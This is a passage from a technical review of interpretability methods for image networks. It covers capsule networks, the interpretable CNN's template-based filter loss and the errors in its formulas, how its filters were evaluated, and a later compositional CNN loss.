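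Poor scaling limits what anyone can learn about the capsule idea, because the tests of parts and hierarchies have used digits, simple characters and small photographs. On digits, a network may have little need for parts. Tawalbeh and Oramas suggest that their MNIST networks needed only a few features and represented them redundantly, while the capsules trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA seemed to respond to complementary regions. Poor scaling does not by itself show that a network lacks a parse tree, since a sound method that needs a lot of computation could scale just as badly.

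### Which capsule designs the evidence covers

A defender of capsules could reply that these studies found faults in particular implementations, not in the idea itself. Mitterreiter and colleagues partly agree, and conclude that CapsNet does not sufficiently implement the idea of a capsule. They expect other designs with softmax routing to have similar problems, but did not test them.

The evidence on EM routing covers only some of the same questions.

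| Question | CapsNet | EM routing |
|---|---|---|
| Do routes vary between images? | Very little below the last routing layer | Not tested |
| Do capsules die? | Yes, in most intermediate layers | Not tested directly |
| Does one dimension control one visual feature? | Often not | Often not |
| Do parts lie within the whole? | Low scores from a doubtful measure | Low scores from the same measure |
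| Can it find known parts in the pixels? | Poorly, judging by accuracy | Not tested |

The vanishing-gradient argument needs modification for EM routing, because matrix capsules store presence separately from pose. A capsule with a low activation can still have large values in its pose matrix, but its votes have little weight in the routing, so training may still neglect it. In the plots of Bondarenko and colleagues, the activations of the intermediate capsules lay roughly between 0.1 and 0.5. These look more like capsules that never clearly indicate presence or absence than like dead capsules.

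These networks may also have been poor examples of EM routing. Bondarenko and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original network's performance, and theirs reached only 97% to 98% on MNIST. Tawalbeh and Oramas had to reduce the number of units per layer from 32 to 12 to train theirs on CIFAR-10, where it reached 72.2%. Neither group used smallNORB, the set of images of toys on which extra routing cycles had made a large difference. If EM routing assembles parts into wholes at all, it probably does so on that dataset.

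The reply is stronger for designs that constrain the lowest capsules. Stacked capsule autoencoders and Flow Capsules train their capsules to draw or move visible parts, so they address the step at which CapsNet failed on the synthetic characters. Neither uses routing by agreement, so the findings about dead capsules and fixed routes are of little use in judging them. GLOM has no routing to test. These designs need separate evidence, and Flow Capsules have some, since their masks match human outlines.

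Mitterreiter and colleagues point out that capsules have no formal definition, which makes it hard to decide whether a later network implements the idea. A supporter can therefore use this defence to blame every failure on the implementation. The definition that Levi and van der Wilk propose would make the claim testable for any design. A network that infers a hierarchy should be able to output the type and pose of each line and each character, and anyone can compare that output with the program's record.

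## How does the interpretable CNN's loss tie a filter to one object part?

Zhang and colleagues' interpretable CNN gives each filter in the chosen layers its own loss, whereas neither of CapsNet's losses directly constrains the lower capsules. Each filter's loss compares the filter's feature map with a set of templates, most of which peak at a single location. The loss needs only the category labels that an ordinary CNN uses, so nobody has to mark object parts.

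Filters in low layers mostly respond to edges, colours and simple textures, so Zhang and colleagues applied the loss only near the top of the network. They modified AlexNet and three networks from the VGG family. In each one, they applied the filter loss to the highest convolutional layer and to a new convolutional layer inserted above it. The new layer has 256 filters in AlexNet and 512 in the VGG networks, and each filter covers a 3 × 3 patch of the maps below. All the convolutional layers except the new one start with weights learned on ImageNet, and training then adjusts all the layers together. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks, whose shortcut connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

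### Templates for every possible location

A filter's feature map $x$ is an $n \times n$ grid. It has no negative values, because the loss acts after ReLU. A cat's head can appear anywhere in a photograph, so each filter has $n^2$ positive templates, one for each location $\mu$ in the grid. The value of the template in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$t^{+}_{ij} = \tau\cdot\max\left(1-\beta\,\frac{\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1}{n},\;-1\right)$$

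The distance $\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1$ counts the steps up, down, left or right from $\mu$, so each template is shaped like a diamond. The constant $\tau$ scales all the values, and $\beta$ sets how quickly they fall with distance. Zhang and colleagues chose $\beta = 4$ and $\tau = 0.5/n^2$. With these settings, the value is $\tau$ at $\mu$, falls to zero at a distance of $n/4$, and stays at $-\tau$ from $n/2$ onward. Round templates would also work, but diamonds are faster to compute.

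There is also one negative template, for images that do not contain the part. All its values are $-\tau$.

On a 3 × 3 map, $\tau$ is 0.5/9, or about 0.056, and the template for the central location is

$$T_{\text{centre}} = \tau\begin{pmatrix}-1 & -\tfrac13 & -1\\[2pt] -\tfrac13 & 1 & -\tfrac13\\[2pt] -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

To score a feature map against a template, multiply each activation by the template value at the same position and add up the products:

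$$s(x,T) = \sum_{ij} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}$$

Suppose a filter fires with strength 3 at the centre, where the cat's head is, and nowhere else. Its score against the central template is $3\tau$. If it also fires with strength 3 in the top left corner, where there is a leg, the corner contributes $-3\tau$ and the score drops to 0. The table gives the scores of both maps against all ten templates.

| Template | One peak (centre) | Two peaks (centre and top left) |
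|---|---|---|
| Centre | $3\tau$ | 0 |
| Top left corner | $-3\tau$ | 0 |
| Top and left edges | $-\tau$ | $-2\tau$ |
| Right and bottom edges | $-\tau$ | $-4\tau$ |
| Each of the other corners | $-3\tau$ | $-6\tau$ |
| Negative template | $-3\tau$ | $-6\tau$ |

The map with one peak has a clear best match, while the map with two peaks fits two templates equally but neither well, because the templates contain negative values. If the values stopped falling at zero, the second peak would not lower the score, which would still be $3\tau$. In the journal version of the paper, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason for letting the templates go below zero.

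### The mask

The masking step also uses the templates. In each filter's map, the positive template for the location $\hat\mu$ of the strongest activation serves as the mask:

$$x^{\text{masked}} = \max\{x \circ T_{\hat\mu},\,0\}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that each activation is multiplied by the template value at the same position. The result is set to zero wherever the template is negative. In the map with two peaks, the peaks are tied, and the network must select one. If it selects the centre, the mask removes the corner activation and the next layer receives only the activation at the head. Selecting the corner removes the activation at the head instead.

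By this formula, a surviving peak of 3 shrinks to 3 × 0.056 = 0.17, but the next layer's weights can make up for a constant factor. On larger maps, the mask also keeps some of the area around the peak. On a 14 × 14 map, it keeps activations up to three steps from the peak, a diamond of 25 out of 196 positions. It multiplies activations at the diamond's edge by a seventh of the factor it uses at the peak.

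The network never uses the negative template as a mask. Even on a photograph of a dog, a cat-head filter keeps the activations around its strongest one. Zhang and colleagues chose this because the category of a new image is unknown until the network has classified it. The journal version adds that a filter's activation strength is not a reliable enough sign of the category to decide whether to block the map.

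### From scores to a loss

The filter loss looks at a filter's maps for all the training images together. Call this set of maps $\mathbf{X}$ and the set of $n^2+1$ templates $\mathbf{T}$. For each template, the scores become probabilities over the maps:

$$p(x|T) = \frac{e^{s(x,T)}}{Z_T}, \qquad Z_T = \sum_{x\in\mathbf{X}} e^{s(x,T)}$$

Each template also has a prior probability, which is $\alpha/n^2$ for a positive template and $1-\alpha$ for the negative one. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = n^2/(1+n^2)$, which makes all the templates equally probable. On a 3 × 3 map, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and each of the ten templates has a prior of 0.1. This setting is convenient, but it doesn't estimate how often the part is missing. With 30 equally common animal categories, for example, 29 of every 30 images come from a category other than the filter's own, yet the negative template's prior on a 3 × 3 map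 is still 0.1.

The loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = \sum_{T}\sum_{x} p(T)\,p(x|T)\,\big[\log p(x)-\log p(x|T)\big], \qquad p(x)=\sum_T p(T)\,p(x|T)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is high when each feature map clearly matches one template.

For example, a filter could produce a 3 × 3 map for each of ten training images. In nine of the maps, there is a single peak of 300, at a different location each time. The tenth image belongs to another category, and its map is empty. Each map then identifies one template almost with certainty, so the loss is very close to its lowest possible value, $-\ln 10$, or −2.30. If the filter produced the same map for all ten images, the map would carry no information about the template, and the loss would be 0.

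An empty map scores 0 against every template, but it matches the negative template because of the denominator $Z_T$. No value in a positive template is lower than $-\tau$, so an active map always scores at least as high against a positive template as against the negative one. The sum $Z_T$ is therefore smallest for the negative template, so an empty map has its largest probability under that template. In the example with ten images, that probability is almost 1.

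A filter can lower its loss by firing more strongly as well as by firing in fewer places. If $Z_T$ were the same for all ten templates, a lone central peak of 3 would give the central template a probability of 0.13, hardly more than its prior of 0.1. A peak of 30 would raise that probability to 0.62, and a peak of 300 to more than 0.999.

### Splitting the loss into category and location

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, and its formula is $-\sum p\log p$. Mutual information equals the entropy of the templates minus the entropy that remains once the map is known, so

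$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}|\mathbf{X})$$

Zhang and colleagues then divide the remaining uncertainty into two questions: whether the part is present at all and, if so, where it is. Let $\mathbf{T}^+$ stand for all the positive templates together, and let $p(\mathbf{T}^+|x)$ be the sum of their probabilities given the map. The probability of a particular location is this sum multiplied by the probability of the location among the positive templates,

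$$p(T_\mu|x) = p(\mathbf{T}^+|x)\,\tilde p(T_\mu|x)$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so substituting this expression into the entropy separates the two questions:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}'|\mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+,x)\,H(\mathbf{T}^+|X=x)$$

The first term depends only on the priors and is a constant, equal to −2.30 for ten equally probable templates. In the second term, $\mathbf{T}'$ is either "some positive template" or "the negative template". This term is low when each map shows clearly whether the part is present. Zhang and colleagues call it the inter-category entropy, since they want a filter to activate for one category and not for the others. The last term, the spatial entropy, is low when a map that fits the positive templates fits only one of them.

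The paper's printed formula for the spatial entropy has a sign error. It sums $\tilde p\log\tilde p$ over the locations but omits the minus sign that an entropy needs, and the decomposition is correct only with that sign. Suppose a map gives the negative template a probability of 0.1 and two locations 0.45 each. The uncertainty about presence is 0.33, and the uncertainty about location is $0.9 \times \ln 2$, or 0.62. They add up to 0.95, which matches the entropy computed directly from the three probabilities. A map that gives a single location the whole 0.9 has no uncertainty about location, so its total is 0.33 and the loss is lower, as intended.

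With the sign as printed, the map with two locations would instead get 0.33 − 0.62 = −0.30. Training would then push filters to fire in several places, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues describe in the text around the formula.

### How the category label comes in

The filter loss doesn't include category labels. By the formula alone, a filter could fire once on some cats and once on some dogs, not fire on the remaining animals, and still have a low loss. A shortcut that Zhang and colleagues take when they calculate the gradient ties each filter to one category.

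They first assign each filter a category $\hat c$, the one whose images activate it most on average:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c\;\underset{x=f(I),\,I\in\mathbf{I}_c}{\text{mean}}\;\sum_{ij}x_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbf{I}_c$ is the set of training images of category $c$. If a filter's activations add up to an average of 12 on cat images and 7 on dog images, it becomes a cat filter. Training then strengthens the preference the filter already had.

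Each training image now has one target template $\hat T$ for the filter. For an image from the filter's category, it is the positive template at the location of the strongest activation. For any other image it is the negative template. The exact gradient of the loss sums over all the templates, but Zhang and colleagues keep only the contribution of the target:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx -\,\frac{p(\hat T)\,\hat t_{ij}}{Z_{\hat T}}\,e^{s(x,\hat T)}\Big\{s(x,\hat T)-\log Z_{\hat T}-\log p(x)\Big\}$$

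Only $\hat t_{ij}$ varies across positions in the map, so the filter loss pushes the map in the direction of the target template. In the two-peak map, with the centre as the target, the loss pushes the activation at the head up and the activation at the leg down by the same amount. On a photograph of a dog, every value in the target template is $-\tau$, so the loss pushes all the cat filter's activations down equally. Training makes these changes indirectly, by adjusting the weights of the filter and of the layers below it.

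The main text also omits this formula's leading minus sign, which appears at the end of the derivation in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. Training moves against the gradient, so code that used the main text's version would weaken the peak and strengthen everything far from it.

The expression in braces is the logarithm of $p(x|\hat T)/p(x)$. It is positive when the target template makes the map more probable than the templates do on average. If the target accounts for nearly all of $p(x)$, the expression approaches $\log(n^2+1)$, or 2.3 for a 3 × 3 map. If the target makes the map less probable than the templates do on average, the expression is negative and the update points away from the target.

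Zhang and colleagues justify the shortcut by assuming that, after the first stage of training, $e^{s(x,\hat T)}$ is much larger for the target than for any other template. Whether this is true depends on how strong the activations are. In the journal version's trained networks, the average peak on a filter's own category ranged from 6.2 to 948.9. On a 14 × 14 map, a lone peak of 948.9 makes the exponential about 127 times as large for the target as for the negative template, while a lone peak of 6.2 makes it only 3% larger. Wider peaks increase the gap, but in the networks with weak activations the other templates were probably not negligible. The update can still point in the right direction in those networks if the expression in braces is positive.

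Calculating $Z_T$ exactly would require running every training image through the network after each update. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from a subset of the maps, revise the estimate gradually and treat it as a constant in the gradient. They estimate $p(x)$ in a similar way.

The filter's map also receives a gradient from the ordinary classification loss. Training multiplies the filter loss's gradient by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the classification gradient. This weight is proportional to the filter's average peak activation and to $1/t$ in the $t$-th pass through the training images. If the filter's activations stay the same, $\lambda$ in the tenth pass is a tenth of its initial value. The filter loss therefore has most of its influence early in training, and the classification loss has relatively more influence later.

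### Why one peak tends to mean one part

None of these formulas compares the content of different images, so a filter that peaked on the head in one photograph and on a leg in the next could have as low a loss as one that always peaked on the head. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* describes the method as enforcing "spatially localized filters", which is a more accurate account of the loss than "one filter, one part".

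 That phrase from the 2025 survey leaves open why a filter should pick out the same thing every time.

The filter loss penalises a filter for responding in more than one place in an image. This also leads the filter to respond to the same part across images, because it applies the same weights at every position in every image. If those weights respond to both heads and legs, the filter will produce two peaks in any photograph that shows both, and the loss will reduce the weaker one. Most photographs of cats show both, so the filter gradually loses its response to one of them.

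This argument fails for parts that seldom appear together. A filter could respond to faces in photographs taken from the front and to tails in photographs taken from behind. It would have a single peak in each photograph, so the loss would not train it to drop either response. The filter would still be entangled, and only comparing its peaks with marked parts could reveal the problem.

The loss also treats each filter independently, so it doesn't push different filters toward different parts. Every cat filter in a layer could end up detecting the head. The network would then lack separateness, even if each filter had a clear meaning.

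### What the journal version changed

In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues describe the loss as the mutual information between feature maps and part locations. The possible locations are the $n^2$ positions in the map and a dummy location for images without the part. Each location has the same template as before, so the calculation does not change, but this description makes it clearer that the location of the part should largely determine where the filter fires. They note that the probabilities of the locations would be simple to calculate if someone had marked the part in every image. Without such labels, the network must estimate the location from its own strongest activation.

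They also state that the mask is separate from the filter loss, and they put it in its own layer. A network can therefore have the mask without the loss, and they trained some networks that way to find out what the loss adds. They also changed $\beta$, which is now only approximately 4 and varies during training.

A smaller correction concerns the information bottleneck, the theory that good intermediate features keep what helps to predict the label and discard the rest. The conference paper claims that interpretable filters *maximise* the mutual information between the image and the feature maps, and explains this as "forgetting" irrelevant information. Forgetting would reduce the mutual information, so the journal version says "minimizes" instead.

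Both sign errors remain, however, and the journal version adds an index error in the score, multiplying $x_{ij}$ by $t_{ji}$ instead of $t_{ij}$. Taken literally, this would compare a peak in the top right corner with a template for the bottom left. The conference version has the indices in the right order.

### What the method assumes about parts

The templates assume that a part is compact. On a 14 × 14 map, a filter that fires equally along a straight tail ten positions long, with its target location in the middle, scores $2.9\tau$ per unit of activation. If it fires only at the middle seven positions, it scores $3.6\tau$. The loss therefore favours a filter for a piece of the tail, and the mask removes the ends anyway. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that such filters can represent only parts in "ball-like areas",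 and they replace the templates with a loss that has no preferred shape. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) also presents their method as a way to relax the assumption about shape.

A part must also appear only once in the image. Zhang and colleagues assume that a shape repeated across an object is probably a texture and not a part, but eyes, legs and wheels are parts that repeat. They respond that the left and right eyes can have different filters, because the eyes' surroundings are mirror images and not identical. A high-layer filter has a receptive field large enough to include those surroundings, so it could learn the difference, but the loss forces it to make a distinction that a person naming the feature might not want. The loss also penalizes a filter that responds to stripes all over a zebra's body, even though stripes are an excellent clue that the animal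 is a zebra. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues accept that the method is unsuitable for textures, and for the low layers that mostly represent them.

A photograph of two cats would give a head filter two peaks, so the method needs images with a single object. For the single-category networks, Zhang and colleagues cropped each target animal out of its photograph using a hand-drawn bounding box. The filter loss uses no part labels, but these experiments needed labels for the location of the whole animal.

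Finally, each part has to belong to one category. Zhang and colleagues assume that a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes look different enough in context to need separate filters, and they leave filters for shared parts to future work. This makes a filter easier to interpret, because a strong activation indicates both a part and an animal. It also means that each category gets only a share of the filters. With 512 filters, 30 kinds of animal get about 17 each, whereas ImageNet's 1,000 categories would get about one for every two categories. Zhang and colleagues recognise that many categories would require either a much larger layer or some loss of accuracy.

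## How well did the interpretable CNN work, and what do its measures miss?

Training an interpretable CNN doesn't require part labels, but checking its filters does. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the method on three sets of photographs with animal parts already marked. The ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part dataset covers 30 kinds of animal, with boxes around heads and legs. Pascal VOC Part covers six kinds, with outlines of their parts. CUB200-2011 has about 11,800 photographs of birds, with the centres of 15 body parts marked. Together the datasets cover 37 categories, counting all the birds in CUB200-2011 as one. Animals are a hard test because their bodies bend, which makes their parts difficult to locate.

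Zhang and colleagues compared interpretable versions of AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16 with ordinary versions. Both versions started with convolutional layers trained on ImageNet and continued training on the same animal photographs. In most experiments, each network learned to distinguish cropped photographs of one kind of animal from other images. Other networks learned to tell the six VOC animals or the 30 ILSVRC animals apart.

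### Two scores for a filter

Part interpretability is an adaptation of network dissection. It finds a filter's active region in much the same way, from the top 0.5% of its activations, but scores each image separately:

1. In each image, calculate the intersection-over-union score between the active region and each labelled part.
2. For each part, calculate the share of the images containing it in which the score is above 0.2.
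3. Take the largest of these shares as the filter's part interpretability.

The result for a layer is the average over its filters. The parts are large because Zhang and colleagues merged the smaller labels. A bird's only labels are head, torso, legs and tail, with the neck and wings included in the torso. The threshold of 0.2 is five times the one in network dissection, and two regions of equal size pass it if they share a third of their area.

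Location instability uses only the filter's strongest activation. If a filter always fires at a cat's shoulder, the distance from its peak to the cat's head should be similar in every photograph. The measure comes from *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017), an earlier paper from the same group. For filter $f$ and landmark $k$, such as the centre of the head, it is

$$D_{f,k}=\sqrt{\operatorname{var}_I\left[\frac{\|p_k-p(\hat\mu)\|}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}\right]}$$

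Here $p_k$ is the landmark's position in image $I$, $p(\hat\mu)$ is the position of the filter's peak, and $w$ and $h$ are the image's width and height. The calculation uses the 100 images with the strongest peaks among those that contain the landmark. Zhang and colleagues then average the results over two or three landmarks and all the filters in the layer.

For example, photographs of 200 by 150 pixels have a diagonal of 250 pixels. If a filter's peak is 45 pixels from the head in half of the photographs and 55 pixels away in the other half, its instability is 5/250, or 0.02. If it peaks on the head in half and on a leg 100 pixels away in the rest, its instability is 50/250, or 0.20.

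### Clearer filters, at some cost in accuracy

The table gives the averages for networks that recognise a single animal. Each cell lists the ordinary network's average first, then the interpretable network's.

| Network | Part interpretability, VOC | Location instability, ILSVRC | Accuracy, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.146 → 0.091 | 95.40% → 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.147 → 0.090 | 96.82% → 94.17% |
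| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.145 → 0.090 | 97.74% → 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.144 → 0.085 | 98.66% → 95.39% |

Part interpretability rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and VOC animal. The exception was VGG-S on sheep, where it fell from 0.287 to 0.251. Location instability fell in every comparison, although the filters' positions still varied considerably. On a 224×224-pixel image, the interpretable VGG-16's average of 0.085 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27 pixels, compared with 46 for the ordinary network.

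VGG-16's error rate on single VOC animals more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%, although its accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points.

When trained with a softmax loss, the interpretable networks classified six VOC animals more accurately than the ordinary networks did. Accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16, from 81.93% to 88.03% for VGG-M and from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters clear meanings early in training makes later learning easier. But each interpretable network also has an extra convolutional layer, which could account for some of the improvement, and they did not report the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same addition.

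The accuracy figures for 30 animals can mislead because they average 30 separate yes-or-no answers for each image. If every image shows only one of the animals, a network that always answered "no" would score 96.67%. The ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73%, barely better than that, and the interpretable version scored 97.99%.

### How much comes from the loss

An interpretable CNN adds an extra layer, a mask and the filter loss to an ordinary CNN. The main text of the 2018 paper gives results only for all three together. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues also report results for networks with an extra ordinary layer and for networks with the mask but no filter loss. The location instability of the top layer on VOC was as follows.

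| Network | Ordinary | With extra ordinary layer | With mask, no filter loss | With mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

The filter loss made almost no difference here, and VGG-16 was slightly more stable without it. The extra layer alone also explains some of the improvement. On the bird photographs of CUB200-2011, adding that layer lowered VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097, and the full method lowered it only to 0.076.

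The mask may make a top-layer filter's position more stable, whatever the filter detects. It removes everything far from each peak in the maps passed to the top layer, so a top-layer filter can respond only near the peaks of the filters below. The effect cannot come from moving the peaks the mask acts on, because the mask multiplies the strongest activation by the template's highest value, which leaves the peak where it was.

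The loss had a clearer effect one layer lower, where the input is not masked. On VOC, the instability of VGG-16's filters in this layer was 0.139 in the ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with the mask and the loss. On ILSVRC, it was 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. The loss contributed more than the mask, but the total reduction was only 9% on VOC and 17% on ILSVRC, much less than in the top layer.

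Neither version of the paper has such controls for part interpretability, even though the mask can affect it directly. Zhang and colleagues calculated the interpretable networks' scores after the mask. This is reasonable for describing what later layers receive, since the activations that the mask removes do not reach them, but it is a poor way to find out how much the filters learned.

The mask could raise the score even if the filters had learned nothing new. On a 14 × 14 map, the top 0.5% of activations averages about one position per image. An ordinary filter may have several of these positions in one photograph and none in the next, and a photograph with none counts as a failure. The mask weakens every activation except the peak, so more of the positions above the threshold will be peaks from different photographs, and more photographs will have an active region that can match a part.

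Zhang and colleagues found better evidence of learning by measuring activations before the mask was applied. They calculated "semantic purity", the share of the filters' total activation that lies within the area the mask will keep. On VOC, it was 57% for VGG-16 with the filter loss and 37% with the mask alone. The figures were 47% and 25% for VGG-M, and 41% and 22% for VGG-S. The loss therefore concentrated the activations, but 43% to 59% of the activation still lay outside that area before masking. A cat-head filter could still respond to the legs, and the mask would hide that response.

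The filter loss also made filters more specific to one animal. In VGG-16 networks trained on the six VOC animals with a logistic loss, a filter's peak was about 12 times as high on its own category as on the others, compared with three times as high without the filter loss. The ratio increased in all six tested combinations of network and classification loss, although some of the increases were small.

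### What the scores can miss

A filter can get a perfect score for part interpretability even if it responds to two parts. The head-and-legs filter scores 0.33 for the head, which also passes the stricter threshold of 0.2. If it gets that score in every photograph, its part interpretability is 1.

The score also doesn't reflect what a filter does in the photographs where it fails. A filter that covers the head in 77% of photographs and the legs in the rest scores 0.77, as does one that covers the head in 77% and has no active region in the rest. The filter loss cannot rule out a filter that switches between parts from one image to the next, so a test should be able to find such filters. Location instability uses the peak's distance from each landmark but not its direction, so it can detect the switch only if the two parts are at different distances from the landmarks. Using several landmarks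 makes a missed switch less likely.

Both measures also favour the compact responses that the method is designed to produce. A filter that responded reliably to all of a zebra's stripes would match no single part well, and its strongest activation could be on the neck in one image and the hip in another. It would score badly on both measures despite having one clear meaning. The improvement therefore shows that filters got better at detecting compact regions, but not that they became easier to interpret in general.

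A filter can have a stable position without having found a part. In the single-animal experiments, the animal fills a cropped image, so the centre of the image may be at a fairly constant distance from the head. None of the comparisons includes a detector that always chooses the centre, which would show how much of a low instability score comes from the cropping alone.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge limits in both of their measures. Part interpretability assumes that a filter should match a named part, but a filter may respond to half a head, or to the place where the torso meets the tail. It also depends on how large an area of the image each activation covers, which the available methods can only approximate. Location instability avoids both problems, but it assumes that the distances between parts stay roughly constant. It would fail for a snake, whose head and tail move closer together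 and further apart as it bends. They conclude that evaluating a filter's interpretability is still an open problem.

Shen and colleagues proposed a measure called inconsistency that would detect the head-and-legs filter. They calculate the share of a filter's active region that falls on each labelled part, then take the entropy of those shares, where lower is better. A filter whose region lies entirely on heads scores 0, while one whose region is split equally between heads and legs scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

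### Heads, torsos and missing parts

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues reported that the top layers usually encoded the heads of animals, based on pictures of the filters' active regions. The journal version repeats this claim but also includes a count that gives a different impression. For the count, Zhang and colleagues looked at filters from networks trained on single VOC animals and named the part each filter responded to. The table groups their labels and, like the part interpretability test, counts the neck as part of the torso.

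| Animal | Head or face | Torso or neck | Legs, feet, wings, hips or tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 19% | 58% | 23% |
| Cat | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Cow | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| Dog | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| Horse | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Sheep | 44% | 52% | 4% |

Heads dominated only for the cat and, less strongly, for the cow. The original percentages are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues named 52 filters for each animal, out of the hundreds in a layer. They do not report having anyone else check these names.

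Whether most filters represented the head or the torso, some parts were left almost uncovered. Only the bird network had any filters labelled as hip or tail, and they made up 6% of the total. Such gaps are to be expected when the loss treats every filter separately. Zhang and colleagues see the selectivity as an advantage, because the network keeps the most distinctive parts of a category. But if a layer has no tail filter, someone who wants to know whether a horse's tail influenced the result has no unit to inspect.

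Shen and colleagues measured coverage directly, using a score they called diversity: the share of pixels where at least a fifth of a layer's filters were active. Some interpretable CNNs could not reach high diversity at any activation threshold, because the active regions of their filters were too small. However, the measure penalises specialised filters. If a layer divided its filters equally among ten parts that did not overlap, only a tenth of the filters would be active at any pixel, and the layer's diversity would be zero.

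### Whether the decision uses the part

Neither part interpretability nor location instability involves the network's output. A filter that finds the cat's head in every photograph would get the same two scores even if the later layers gave it a weight of zero.

The journal version gives some evidence that the filters carry useful information. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell birds from random images using only the highest activation of a single filter. With the best threshold for each filter, average accuracy was 82.4% for interpretable VGG-16 filters and 72.1% for ordinary ones. For VGG-M, it was 80.2% and 69.9%. This shows that one could use the filters to recognise birds, but the network may combine them differently.

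They also made heat maps with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients to find the image regions that matter for a prediction. The maps for the interpretable layer tended to highlight particular parts of the animal. These maps come closer to testing what the decision depends on, but they combine all the filters in a layer and do not show whether the filter labelled "head" was responsible.

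Adversarial attacks gave an indirect hint that the interpretable networks relied on different features from the ordinary ones. The average alteration needed to fool VGG-M was about 20% smaller for the interpretable version. For VGG-16, it was only 4% smaller, well within the variation between images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower robustness to the interpretable networks' use of parts instead of textures, but they did not test that explanation. They also report no more direct test of what the decision depends on, such as silencing the head filters and comparing the change in the "cat" score with the change from silencing an equal number of other filters.

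### Residual networks and later tests

The journal version, like the 2018 paper, leaves out residual networks because of their shortcut connections. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* had already used the location measure in a post-hoc analysis of two residual networks, so the measure was not the reason for leaving them out.

Shen and colleagues later trained interpretable CNNs based on ResNet-18, a residual network, and DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. On single VOC animals, accuracy fell from 97.77% to 93.30% for ResNet-18 and from 98.29% to 96.55% for DenseNet-121. On birds, it fell from 99.81% to 97.12% for ResNet-18 and from 99.92% to 99.22% for DenseNet-121. The method can therefore be used on such networks, but ResNet-18 lost more accuracy on VOC than any of the four original networks did.

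These results give little evidence about whether the filters in a residual network became clearer. Shen and colleagues did not use the two 2018 measures, which they considered suitable only for compact parts. By their own measures, their competing method was more consistent than the interpretable CNN at the same level of diversity. The study is also not an independent replication. Its corresponding author, Quanshi Zhang, was the first author of the 2018 paper, and its accuracy figures for the interpretable VGG-16 on VOC and on birds are identical to those published in 2018.

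Independent tests are hard to find. *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shares no authors with the 2018 paper, but its experiments include only the successor by Shen and colleagues, not the original method. Guo, Yang and colleagues object that people still need post-hoc methods to discover which concept each filter in an interpretable CNN represents. The journal version of the 2018 paper supports this objection, because a person had to name the filters by hand after training.

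Guo and colleagues also say the original method's filters are not class-specific. This claim is harder to accept, because training assigns each filter a category, and in the journal version's measurements, filters fired several times as strongly for their own animal as for others.

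## What other losses and structures shape the features of a CNN?

The filter loss scores each filter separately against compact templates, and a person still has to name the filters after training. Other researchers replaced the templates with different constraints. Some trained groups of filters to respond similarly or reserved filters for particular classes, using only the labels already needed to train a classifier. Others tied features to named concepts or to stored examples.

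### Filters that agree within a group

Shen and colleagues divided the filters of one high layer into groups and trained the filters in each group to fire in the same places. They called the result a compositional CNN. Each group should come to represent one object part, or a region with no fixed shape, such as the sky. Fong and Vedaldi had earlier found that a CNN usually represents a part with a set of filters rather than a single one.

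The similarity of filters $i$ and $j$ is the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between their feature maps over the training images, plus 1 to keep it from being negative. If $A_1,\ldots,A_K$ are the groups and $\Omega$ is the whole layer, the loss is

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{S(A_k,A_k)}{S(A_k,\Omega)}, \qquad S(A,B)=\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}(1+\rho_{ij})$$

Here $S(A,B)$ is the sum of the similarities between the filters in $A$ and those in $B$, so each fraction is the share of a group's total similarity that lies inside the group. With five large groups of equal size, if the filters in each group are identical and uncorrelated with all the others, every fraction is 2/6 and the loss is −1.67. If all the filters in the layer are identical, every fraction is 1/5 and the loss is −1. The loss is also about −1 if no two filters are correlated. This loss therefore discourages a layer in which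 every filter detects the head, whereas the original filter loss permits one.

Training has to find both the groups and the weights. When the weights are fixed, choosing the best groups is a standard problem called spectral clustering. Shen and colleagues regrouped the filters once per pass through the training images and adjusted the weights between regroupings.

For networks that distinguish several categories, they added a second loss. Let $z^{(p)}$ be a vector that holds each group's average activation on image $p$, and let $\mathbf{I}_c$ be the images of category $c$:

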